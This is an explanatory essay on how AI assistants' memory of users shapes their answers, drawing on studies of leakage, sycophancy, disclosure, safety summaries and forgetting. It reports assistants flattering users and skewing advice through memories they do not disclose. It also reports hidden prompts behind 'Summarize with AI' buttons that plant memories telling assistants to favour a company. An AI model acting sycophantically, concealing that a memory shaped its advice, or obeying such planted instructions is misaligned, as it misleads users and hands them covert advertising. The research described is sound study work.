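The second reason is the scoring. The judge marked each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a failure. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and a sample failed if any of the three answers did. This is reasonable because a single inappropriate remark can do damage, as the shared screen shows, but a user normally gets only one answer. Counting single answers, the median failure rate is 28 percent for leakage and about 87 percent for sycophancy. If every sample had been equally difficult,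 28 percent per answer would have become 63 percent (1 − 0.72³) over three. The actual figure is lower, at 53 percent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same samples. The controls got only one answer each, so the fair comparison for their 16.5 percent is 28 percent, not 53.

The judge also made mistakes. A person who rescored 52 of the leakage answers accepted about a third of those the judge had failed. The judge was better at ranking models than at measuring how often they failed. Six people who compared answers from eight models ranked the models in much the same order as the judge had.

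Other checks make the results hard to dismiss altogether. When Pulipaka and colleagues paired 50 questions of each kind with somebody else's memories, leakage fell from 4–59.5 percent, depending on the model, to 2–20 percent, and sycophancy fell from 59–100 percent to 6–42 percent. So the particular memories caused most of the leakage and sycophancy. With no memories, five models still averaged about 30 percent on sycophancy. Some of that may be coincidence, since the judge could see the user's beliefs even when the model couldn't, and may have counted answers as sycophantic when they merely happened to agree with those beliefs.

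The table also shows that a model can be discreet and still make good use of its memories. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked relatively little and almost never missed a memory it should have used. GPT-4o also leaked little, but this seems to be partly because it used few memories. Across all the models, leaking memories and failing to use them were only weakly related. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

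PersistBench's biggest limitation as a test of when to mention something sensitive is its definition of failure. Under the judge's rules, a memory belongs in an answer if the user asks for it, if the answer would be wrong without it, or if it makes the answer materially more useful. The rules don't cover who might be reading or how the user would feel. An assistant that replied to the question about lamb by bringing up the relapse might well pass, and so might one that warned the woman about the cottage in front of her partner. PersistBench tests whether a model can recognise an irrelevant memory, but discretion also involves sometimes leaving out relevant ones.

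### Can rearranging the memories help?

A model given one undivided list of facts about a user has to work out which ones to ignore for each question. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried sorting the list first. A model put each memory under one of eleven headings, such as health, employment or romantic relationships, and the sorted list replaced the original in the input. Every memory stayed in the list with its wording unchanged. In a second version, the sorting model could add up to two headings of its own. In a third, it also divided each heading into smaller ones.

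They tested this on PersistBench with seven models. The fixed headings cut leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points, the flexible headings by 8.8 and the subdivided ones by 4.2. The flexible version helped every model. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, went from 69 to 55 percent. Hannoon and colleagues also tried other defences, with these average failure rates (the leakage figure for flexible headings is the baseline minus 8.8):

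| What the model received | Leakage | Useful memories missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Everything, under flexible headings | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only memories worded similarly enough to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| One list, with an instruction to ignore memories by default | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Flexible headings and the same instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |

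Sorting is the only one of these that reduced leakage without making the models less useful, and it adds very little overhead, but most of the leakage remained. A blunt instruction from Pulipaka and colleagues tells the model to use a memory only if it can't answer correctly otherwise, and never to mention sensitive information about health, relationships or finances. This reduced leakage far more, by half, but caused about eight more failures in every hundred questions where memory would have helped.

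A model can't mention a memory it never receives, so selecting memories by their similarity to the user's question can prevent leakage. But useful memories often don't resemble the question. "The user has coeliac disease" is not much like "What should I cook on Friday?" At the strictest setting that Pulipaka and colleagues tried, leakage disappeared, but the models failed on 97 percent of the questions that called for a memory. A similarity filter would also probably let through the memories that need the most care, since the relapse resembles a question about wine and the lost pregnancy resembles a question about a baby shower.

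None of the arrangements of headings reduced sycophancy much, and it stayed at about 95 percent. This isn't surprising, because a designer's opinion about fabric belongs under the same heading as a question about fabric. The problem is how much weight the model gives that opinion.

Hannoon and colleagues acknowledge that 16 memories is far fewer than a long-term user accumulates, and that sorting works less well for memories that belong under several headings. The relapse, for example, is both a health matter and something her sister doesn't know. ChatGPT's project memories are separated more strictly than those in Hannoon's version, where the model still has access to every memory. Claude also has project memories, according to Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*.

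### What developers tell their models

An assistant's behaviour depends partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic publishes its core instructions for Claude in *System Prompts*. In the April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model that users can turn memory on and off, and to check for a memory tool before claiming to have no access to memory. The parts on tone and users' wellbeing cover details such as emoji and swearing, but they contain no rule about when to raise something a user said months ago. The closest is an instruction not to reflect painful experiences back to people in a way that makes them worse.

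Such a rule may exist outside the published prompt. When Willison asked Claude where one of its unpublished instructions came from, it replied that Anthropic adds separate, unpublished blocks for particular features, including notes on the memory system. Claude was describing its own input and could be wrong. If it's right, the published prompt isn't enough for outsiders to judge Claude's rules on bringing up sensitive information.

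The sensitive-topic rules that Anthropic does explain to users cover what Claude saves. Claude can't bring up what it hasn't saved, but that is less helpful to someone who wants it to remember and be tactful. If the woman who lost her pregnancy has let Claude save sensitive topics and then turns the setting off, Claude deletes every sensitive item it has saved, including any gluten allergy. She can delete just one item instead, but Claude may then say something tactless about that subject because it no longer remembers what she said. The notices could have a similar drawback. The Next Web cites David Gewirtz's point at ZDNET that a warning every time the subject comes up may not reassure someone who is struggling and wants help.

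Instructions may matter less than one would hope. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of their test on five models with three system prompts that imitated those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. No style was consistently better than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 38 percent of the leakage samples with each of the ChatGPT and Gemini styles and on 50 percent with the Claude style, while Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly worse with the ChatGPT style than with the other two. They also had a program write rules for using memories by learning from examples of failure. The rules distinguished carefully between relevant and irrelevant memories, and worked well for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Hannoon and colleagues tried the same rules on seven other models, average leakage was 56.2 percent, the same as without them.

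OpenAI gives users more direct control over what ChatGPT mentions. They can highlight a passage in ChatGPT's memory summary and choose "Don't mention this again", where that option is available. They can also tell ChatGPT in a chat not to use the information in future responses. OpenAI's help page puts both under one heading, but asking ChatGPT not to mention something is different from asking it not to use it. The woman who lost her pregnancy would want the assistant to take the loss into account before congratulating her, without mentioning it.

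OpenAI doesn't say on its help page how much the control reduces future references. The company's published scores for following preferences don't show this either. In the example test OpenAI gives, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, so ChatGPT gets credit for using a memory rather than for leaving one out.

A permanent ban is also too crude for most of the cases above. The woman who relapsed wants the assistant to stay silent about her drinking at dinner, but not the next time she writes at two in the morning. OpenAI says users can give instructions in the memory summary about which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when, so she could write "Don't mention my drinking unless I bring it up first." That is a much better rule, close to the one a friend would follow without being told, but she has to know the summary page exists and be willing to type the subject into it. She could instead highlight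 a passage about her drinking, but there may not be one, because the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT remembers.

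## Should it say when a memory is shaping its answer?

An assistant that obeys an instruction not to mention something can still use it, and the user may have no way of telling. Suppose an accountant told his assistant two years ago that he'd had a breakdown and spent six weeks off work. Now he asks which of two job offers to take. One would make him finance director of a fast-growing company, and the other is much like his present job but at a quieter firm. If the assistant knew nothing about him, it would usually recommend the first. Because it has recalled the breakdown, it recommends the second and emphasizes the regular hours without saying why they matter.

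A tactful friend might do the same, but the accountant won't realise that the answer about the two jobs is partly a judgement about him.

### Would a good friend say so?

He asked for a comparison of two jobs. Opening the answer with the worst six weeks of his life would suggest that he can never ask about work again without his breakdown coming up. A colleague might also be reading over his shoulder. People also wouldn't want an assistant to announce every influence, even that it chose a recipe because they are vegetarian.

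An assistant differs from a friend here because the accountant may not know what it remembers about him. When a friend steers him towards the quieter firm, he can guess what she is thinking of and tell her that he's fine now. Nagel thought his two party guests could politely ignore the hostile review without deceiving each other because each knew that the other knew. The accountant may have forgotten that he told the assistant, or may never have realised that it kept the information. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the memories examined in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) without the user explicitly asking it to.

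Silent use of a memory also has to improve the answer, and it often doesn't. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which people compared answers written with and without memories of the user. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9 percent, and rated the two about the same in the rest. When the prompt called for more aggressive personalisation, the share preferring the answer without memory rose to 49.3 percent. The test used pairs selected because memory made a substantial difference, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

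### What he can't see, he can't correct

The accountant's breakdown may have had little to do with long hours. Perhaps he had a bullying manager, in which case the quieter firm is no safer than the other. Perhaps he has worked sixty-hour weeks happily ever since. He could explain either in one sentence if he knew the breakdown had affected the advice.

Errors of this kind are harder to notice when the system has inferred something the user never said. Tom's Guide points out that a user can spot and delete a wrong fact in seconds, but a wrong assumption may shape every later answer unnoticed. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that assistants remembered things inaccurately or applied them in the wrong context. They wanted to see how memory influenced the answers, and struggled most with information the system had inferred.

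Sometimes the memory is about a company rather than the user. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than fifty prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If an assistant relies on one of these memories without saying so, the user receives an advertisement without knowing it, and tact is no reason to keep that quiet.

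The assistant could give the reason without naming the memory. It could tell the accountant that the director's job will probably mean long hours and ask how much that matters to him, and he could reply that he likes being busy. This works when the memory only adds a consideration. It is less honest when the memory reverses the recommendation, because he would still think the assistant would tell anyone to take the quieter job. In that case the assistant should either recommend what it would recommend to anyone, with the hours as a caveat, or tell him that something he said before has affected its view.

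### How much can a profile change advice?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured such effects using the real chat histories of 38 American students. For two weeks, the students used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 queries each in one continuous conversation. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, then gave the histories to several models and asked them for advice on ten personal conflicts.

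The conflicts were adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and all were cases where the community had decided they had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 percent of a sample of 300.

Each model answered with no history, with the student's whole history, and with a short memory profile distilled from it:

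| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with whole history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

A short profile raised sycophancy far more than the full history did in three of the five models. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts. Two other results support this. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference to sycophancy. And when they replaced the history with conversations unrelated to the student, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

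This is a problem for anyone who wants the assistant to say which memory shaped its answer, because there may be no single memory that did. If the accountant's assistant tells him he was right to shout at his brother, the cause could be that it has a profile of him at all, rather than any particular line in it.

The students also read pairs of short political explanations on ten topics, one written with their history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their views. On average, history made no significant difference for either model tested, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini, but it did when the model could work out the student's politics. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model had a very accurate picture of those politics than when it made no guess.

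Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48 percent of pairs. Some of that may be ordinary variation, since a model rarely writes the same answer twice and the study had no pairs in which both answers were written without history. The students could also compare the versions side by side, while a normal user sees one answer and can't tell that another user would have received a different one.

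The study is small, its participants were all students, and it used a simple home-made memory because companies don't give outside researchers access to their own memory features through the developer API. The null result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, suggests that the problem isn't inevitable. PersistBench also found that stored beliefs skewed answers. User satisfaction would be a poor way to detect the problem. CJR cites a paper in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the models that gave them.

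### Do people trust an assistant more when they can see its memory?

According to Xu and colleagues' summary of a pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos (2025), giving a chatbot a memory that users couldn't see lowered their opinion of it, while a visible memory raised it. The study's title, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy*, suggests that memory can make a chatbot seem more intelligent even as users trust it less. A pilot can't settle the matter, and a chatbot that people rate more highly doesn't necessarily tell them accurately how it reached its answers.

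A more practical benefit of mentioning memories openly is that users can notice mistakes. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) is a field study of a chatbot for managing stress. For one group of participants, the chatbot remembered measurements from a ring they wore and brought them up in conversation. People in this group less often doubted that the chatbot understood them, but it sometimes got things wrong. One participant complained that after good nights "the chatbot said that my sleep was bad", although the ring had given a high score. The participant could object because the chatbot had made the claim openly. If it had only suggested an early night, the mistake would have looked like ordinary advice.

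The mentions may also have changed what people talked about. Participants whose chatbot cited their body data wrote more about their bodies, by 0.56 of a standard deviation (a moderate difference), but they didn't use significantly more words for distress or emotion. This suggests that mentioning the accountant's breakdown every time it shapes an answer could turn a conversation about jobs into one about his health.

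### Mentions that draw out more

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) examined another drawback of an assistant bringing up what it remembers: users respond by revealing more. In the main experiment, the model Claude Sonnet 5 played all 300 users, each with 24 attributes, such as age, income and disability, taken from one respondent to an American census survey. Each simulated user held 80 conversations with an assistant that could read summaries of the earlier ones, and 80 with an assistant that couldn't. The software summarised every conversation in both versions, so the two sets of summaries differed only because the conversations had gone differently.

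A model then read each record and guessed the attributes. Averaged over four assistant models, it got 59.3 percent right when the assistant had used memory and 53.3 percent when it hadn't. Overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income, count for less in these percentages. The six-point gap is roughly one and a half attributes out of 24. The records would have revealed most of the same information without memory, though the gap generally grew as the conversations continued.

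Users made the extra disclosures after the assistant had replied. In their opening messages, the two versions barely differed, with 21.2 and 20.5 percent revealing an attribute outright. In later messages, the figures were 18.5 percent with memory and 12.1 percent without. In one example, a user mentions working changing shifts. In a later conversation, the assistant takes this for granted, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which is also saved to memory.

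It would be easy to conclude that silent use is safer than mention, but Kaneko and colleagues use "mention" more broadly than ordinary speech does. They include presuppositions, where an answer never states the fact but makes sense only if it is true. Much of that is silent use. To separate the effects, they continued the conversations for ten more sessions while another model edited the assistant's replies:

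| What the editing model removed | First outright disclosures per 1,000 attributes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 |
| Statements of the attribute and requests to confirm it | 50 |
| Those and presuppositions | 37 |

Removing the open mentions prevented 8 disclosures, and removing the presuppositions as well prevented another 13. An assistant that never mentions what it remembers can therefore still lead people to disclose more by presupposing it.

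Staying silent didn't protect the simulated users either. If they corrected a wrong guess, they revealed the right value, but if they let it stand, the system often recorded it and guessed it again later. In runs where a filter stopped them from stating attributes, they could refuse to discuss a subject, but those without health insurance refused more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned towards "not covered", so it was right more often about uninsured people and wrong more often about insured ones. An assistant that asked the accountant, "Should I take your breakdown into account?" could put him in the same position, because even replying "I'd rather not go into that" would reveal something.

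It is uncertain how far this carries over to people. A model playing a user can't feel ashamed or close the app in annoyance. The attributes were mostly census facts, which are much less personal than a confession. Kaneko and colleagues also removed any request that would change an attribute, such as moving house. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether mentioning memories helps users catch outdated ones, which is one of the best reasons to mention them.

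A pilot had eight human participants, who each brought their own real requests to 30 conversations. The assistant's memory was switched on or off every five conversations. Participants were told not to state any of eight attributes, yet after the last conversation the model had between three and six right for each person. Across all participants, it first guessed 31 attributes correctly with memory on and 7 with it off, and every participant had more in the memory-on conversations. If memory had made no difference, the chance of all eight showing that pattern would have been about 1 in 256. For seven participants, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute they didn't remember stating. With memory on, participants left 80 percent of the assistant's mentions uncorrected, confirmed 11 percent and corrected 5 percent. The direction of the effect seems to hold for people, but eight participants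 are too few to establish its size.

The best remedy in the simulations was to instruct the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about an attribute unless the user raised it. Kaneko and colleagues tried this on two models, and disclosure fell to about the level without memory. The answers stayed as helpful and kept most of their consistency with earlier conversations. But the instruction also prevents the assistant from volunteering that it is relying on a memory, which would let the user correct it. It may not prevent the memory from silently influencing the answer. The assistant could follow the instruction and still give the accountant softer advice because of his past, since recommending the quieter firm would make sense for many people and so presupposes nothing about a breakdown.

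### A list of sources

A note outside the conversation might tell him that a memory was used without requiring a reply. ChatGPT does something similar by listing Sources under an answer. Depending on the source, he can open it, correct it, delete it or mark it as not relevant. If he finds the old conversation about his breakdown listed under the job advice, he can tell that it probably influenced the advice. The list can stay closed until he taps it, which is more discreet than a sentence in the answer.

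OpenAI admits that the list can be incomplete. Even a complete list of memories could not fully explain some influences, because they occur before ChatGPT starts to write. For example, it may use remembered details to word a web search, so a user's location or diet affects which pages it reads.

A complete list of the memories that reached the model would still not show which ones mattered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI systems do, recommends that a system also record where each memory came from, whether it is still valid, and which claims or actions it affected. The last of these is the hardest. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the assistant recommends the quieter firm when it has the note about the breakdown, and *r*₀ the chance when it doesn't. If the note never pushes the other way, the share of those recommendations that are due to the note is

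(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁.

Suppose the chance of hearing "take the quieter job" is 0.6 with the memory (*r*₁) and 0.3 without it (*r*₀). Then half the people in his position who hear that advice would have heard it anyway, and nobody can tell from one answer which half he is in. In the Reddit test, the profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy from 30 to about 75 percent, so about three in five of its sycophantic answers would not have been sycophantic without the profile. An honest label would say that a memory may have affected the answer, but users would probably soon ignore it if it appeared under every answer.

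### Asking, and reading the summary

He could also ask, "Did anything I told you before affect this?" That leaves the timing to him, as friends usually do with painful subjects. But he has to suspect something first, and anyone holding his phone can ask too. The reply is also limited evidence, because the model writes it like any other answer. It may be able to list the notes in its input, but it has no record of how much each one counted. It can be tactful to leave a painful fact unmentioned, but if he sincerely asks, an assistant that has the note in front of it would be lying if it said it considered only the two jobs, and it shouldn't do that even when it can't tell how much the note mattered.

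A summary that the accountant can review lets him correct the record before it affects anything. Jain and colleagues suggest pinning the profile at the top of the chat and marking which details inform each answer. That would be fine for a formatting preference, but it would put the accountant's breakdown at the top of the screen every time he opened the app. A page he has to open deliberately would suit him better.

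Even then he may not find what he is looking for, because OpenAI's summary can leave out details, and a reader can't correct an omission. He also can't easily tell whether a sentence fairly describes what he said. To check that, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* compared stored ChatGPT memories with the message that had triggered them, the rest of the conversation and the user's wider history. He would need at least a link from each sentence to the conversation behind it, and Xu and colleagues recommend that systems preserve such links. Workplace research gives some support for showing people this material. *VizCopilot* (2025) describes a chatbot that displayed the documents and other context it was using. This helped users correct the context when it didn't fit their task, but they still found it difficult to check the answers and trust the AI-written summaries.

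A more direct test is to compare the answer with one written without memory. Jain and colleagues suggest that software could do this automatically to detect sycophancy. The accountant can do a rough version with ChatGPT's temporary chats, which can run with or without his existing memories. He could ask about the two jobs in three personalised temporary chats and three unpersonalised ones. If he got the quieter firm every time in the first set and the director's job every time in the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because if each job were equally likely in every chat, a complete split in either direction would happen about once in 32 tries. The unpersonalised chats also leave out his standing instructions, so the result would show that something ChatGPT had about him changed the advice, but not whether it was the breakdown.

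## When is forgetting the failure?

The accountant might reasonably prefer job advice from a chat that knows nothing about his breakdown. But a woman who is allergic to penicillin should want the assistant to remember her allergy when she asks what to take for a sinus infection, because she may not think to mention it again.

Arguments for a duty to remember start with physical safety, but people also make them for users in crisis and for companions that invite a long relationship. These arguments justify different amounts of memory, and the one about companions is the hardest to assess.

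### An allergy mentioned in passing

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, studied assistants that run on the user's own device. This keeps private conversations off a company's servers, but the device has little room to store them. Such an assistant can hold past conversations in a key-value cache, a record of text the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process everything again for each reply. For the model they tested, a month of conversation (about 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words) would need 5.7 gigabytes, compared with 3.8 for the model itself. The assistant therefore has to delete some of the record, and a program called an eviction policy selects which parts.

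Earlier tests had suggested that a good policy could discard 80 percent of the cache and still keep important facts about the user. Zhu and colleagues noticed that those tests compressed the conversation and the question about it together. Many policies score each piece of old text by "attention", a measure of how strongly the model connects it with other text. If the question about medicine is already there, the allergy gets a high score and the policy keeps it. But a real assistant has to compress Monday's conversation before the user asks about her sinuses on Friday.

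To see how much this mattered, they wrote 100 conversations of thirty rounds each, mostly about reminders, the weather and shopping lists. In each one the user mentioned two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy, a medication or an emergency contact. The question that called for each fact came at the end. This is how often the assistant got the fact right:

| What stayed in the cache | Policy could see the question | Question hidden |
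|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96% | 97% |
| 20%, scored by attention from the latest stretch of text (SnapKV) | 83% | 1% |
| 20%, scored by attention from a single point at the end (probe) | 87% | 0% |
| 20%, scored by attention added up over the whole conversation (H2O) | 8.5% | 0% |

The percentages cover six kinds of fact together, so they aren't a separate result for allergies.

H2O failed even though it ranked the facts fairly well. The software divided each conversation into about 161 blocks and kept 32. It reserved about 25 of those for the opening and the most recent text, which left only seven for H2O to choose. H2O ranked the blocks containing the fact between 16th and 59th, which was above average but well outside the top seven. When Zhu and colleagues let it keep 40 percent of the cache, recall rose to 43 percent. Recall reached 96.5 percent with 80 percent of the cache, but compressing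 so little had little benefit.

The assistant at least failed fairly safely. In 196 of 198 failures it asked the user for the missing fact, and it never invented a different drug or contact. Zhu and colleagues call this recoverable, which is true only if the user knows the answer. They mention elder care as one use for such assistants, and elderly people who rely on one to keep track of their tablets may be the least able to name them.

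The experiment can't show how often ChatGPT would forget an allergy, because the conversations followed templates, the models were small, and ChatGPT keeps its memories as text outside the cache. But any rule about what to keep still has to work without knowing what the user will ask later. Forgetting can also have causes other than limited space. Claude's default of leaving health out of memory would exclude a penicillin allergy however much room there was.

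Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping important facts in a separate store, roughly like a saved memory. When they asked the same model to write down lasting facts as it went along, it later recovered the allergy in 51 percent of cases. It failed in the rest because it had never written the allergy down. That is still a poor rate for an allergy, but a user can read a short list and notice what is missing, which she can't do with a cache.

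They also recommend that the assistant confirm what it stores, with something like "noted, allergic to penicillin". This lets her correct a mistake on the spot, but it also gives her a reason not to mention the allergy again, so the company takes on a responsibility when its assistant confirms the note. If a decay rule later deletes the note and she isn't told, she may be less safe than if the assistant had never claimed to remember.

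### Notes for a crisis

A user with an allergy presumably wants the assistant to remember it. Someone who has talked about suicide may want the assistant to forget that conversation, but OpenAI has built a form of memory that doesn't depend on the user's agreement.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A request may look ordinary unless ChatGPT knows that the user showed signs of distress or harmful intent in an earlier conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when it should do so. ChatGPT may use a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, for instance to calm a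 conversation down, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative.

The notes are a form of persistent memory, though OpenAI says they aren't meant as long-term memory or for general personalisation. It keeps them "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long.

The company tested the changes on conversations written to imitate difficult, high-risk cases, and reported these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

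| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these gains may be smaller than they look. A 50 percent improvement could mean going from 60 safe responses in a hundred to 90, or from 20 to 30. The results for one long conversation can't show much about notes carried between conversations. The other row doesn't isolate the notes' effect either, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to handle such context more carefully.

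In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because confusing "The user has thought about suicide" with "The user is planning suicide" could change every answer that follows, even though both are equally relevant to safety. OpenAI also found that people had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about everyday chats, but it doesn't show how a wrong note affects the person it describes.

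The limited safety uses that OpenAI describes on its help page continue when memory is off and can also occur in temporary chats. The page doesn't name safety summaries, but its wording about rare, high-risk situations closely matches the announcement. A user who opens an unpersonalised temporary chat therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT is starting without any earlier context.

### Should the user be able to refuse?

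Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Sunday night that he has been thinking about killing himself. On Monday he is embarrassed and turns memory off. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks a question about his pills that would seem ordinary from anyone else.

A friend who had been with him on Sunday would hear that question differently than if a stranger had asked it, and nobody would think the friend had wronged him by remembering. If the memory setting also removed the warning, people could switch off the protection when they most needed it. They might do so by accident, since someone who turns off memory is probably thinking about tact or privacy, not the warning. The argument is even stronger if he has talked about hurting his former wife, because she is the one in danger and she hasn't agreed to let him opt out.

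The best counterargument is that people may stop confiding. Someone who knows he can't stop ChatGPT from keeping a note may not tell it about Sunday night, and then he gets no help on Sunday either. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and OpenAI's tests couldn't have detected it, because they began with people who had already said something worrying.

False alarms are also likely to be common, simply because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand is at serious risk, and that the system writes a note about 90 percent of those users and 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users it would write 90 notes about people at risk and 999 about people who weren't. The share of notes that were right would be

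90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8 percent.

The others might be about novelists, nurses or people grieving for someone else. OpenAI hasn't published the rates needed to do this calculation properly.

Whether that many mistakes would be acceptable depends on the consequences of a note. A novelist who gets a slightly more cautious answer loses little. But OpenAI can do more than adjust answers. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) explains that automated systems flag some conversations and trained staff review them, taking account of patterns of behaviour over time. OpenAI may ban the user, and it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. In rare cases of acute distress, it may notify the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. The company doesn't say whether safety summaries contribute to these decisions.

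It also doesn't describe any way for users to read, correct or challenge a summary. The man can find and delete a saved memory, but he may never learn that this note exists. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, where many more people have innocent reasons to ask alarming questions.

On balance, an exception that users can't refuse seems defensible if it affects only how the assistant answers. It is easier to defend for threats to others than for self-harm, where an adult has a stronger claim to decide what others do with his disclosure. In both cases the company should publish how long it keeps the notes and whether reviewers can see them. Users should also be able to find out about a note eventually. Telling them immediately could tip off someone planning violence, or put the word "suicide" on a screen the man's family can see. Telling them once the note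 has expired would avoid most of these risks.

The exception is also narrow. The woman who drank after fourteen months sober hadn't mentioned suicide, self-harm or hurting anyone, so by OpenAI's description her relapse alone wouldn't lead to a note. If she had turned memory off, she couldn't count on ChatGPT to remember the relapse the next time she wrote.

### What being forgotten tells people

Some forgetting hurts people even when it puts nobody in danger. Ray, Gomillion and colleagues (2019), in *On Being Forgotten*, asked 56 students at a British university to record every time in two weeks that somebody forgot something about them. The students reported 461 cases, or about eight each. Most involved an earlier conversation or a personal detail, such as a name or degree subject. In nine cases out of ten the other person didn't apologise.

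After each incident, students rated how important they felt to the person who had forgotten, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change. The average was 3.73, a small but consistent drop. Students attributed about three-quarters of the incidents to something other than the relationship, for example that the person had met too many people that week. Excluding all the incidents they blamed on the relationship raised the average only to 3.84.

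The diary's obvious weakness was that it told students to look out for being forgotten, so Ray and colleagues ran an experiment that never mentioned the subject. Forty-four people each had an increasingly personal conversation with a stranger who was secretly working for the researchers. They then read the stranger's supposed notes, which either recorded the conversation well or left out most of what they had said. Those whose words were mostly left out felt that the conversation had mattered less to the stranger, and liked the stranger less. Being remembered didn't raise either rating. People seem to expect to be remembered and to notice mainly when they aren't.

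In another experiment, 286 people read about someone who remembered or forgot a friend's food preference. They rated the information as mattering less to that person when it was forgotten (2.96) than when it was remembered (4.58). The effect was about the same for casual friends and very close ones.

Among people, this is a sensible inference. *The Psychology of Being Forgotten*, an outline of planned research, points out that people remember better what they attend to and care about. People also seem to make the same inference from their own memory. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, Murphy, Stefanidi and Brewer (2025) found that people judged scientific theories they had recalled to be more important than those they hadn't.

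When software forgets something, users can't infer that it wasn't interested in them. An assistant may lose a record of an allergy because only seven memory blocks were free. Users may know this and still mind. For a master's thesis, *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed twelve users of ChatGPT and Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. When a chatbot forgot something they had disclosed, they often experienced it as a failure to recognise them, and not only as a technical fault, especially if the disclosure mattered to them. How much the forgetting disrupted the relationship depended on how they interpreted it, and many repaired the conversation themselves. Danisan recruited partly by asking for people whose companion had forgotten important conversations, so the interviews can't show how common such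 feelings are.

Remembering can mislead people in the opposite direction. Pintea and Ray's *Deliberate Memory Display Can Enhance Conveyed Value* found, in experiments with simulated job interviews and first meetings, that showing someone you remember them can convey that you value them. A companion app can do this for millions of users at almost no cost, and a user may feel valued although nobody has thought about her.

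### When a companion changes

If forgetting someone's food preference can make them feel less important, losing years of shared history might feel much worse. But most of the evidence is about other changes to companions.

The best-known case is Replika's removal of erotic role play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day afterwards. People can be expected to complain when a company removes something they have paid for, but many of these users also seem to have been closely attached to Replika. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users expected to mourn the loss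 of Replika more than that of a favourite app or car, though less than that of a pet.

Users felt that the companion was no longer the same after it started refusing their advances with "let's change the subject", even though it hadn't forgotten them. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people judged that changes in someone's morality or personality disrupt identity more than changes in memory do.

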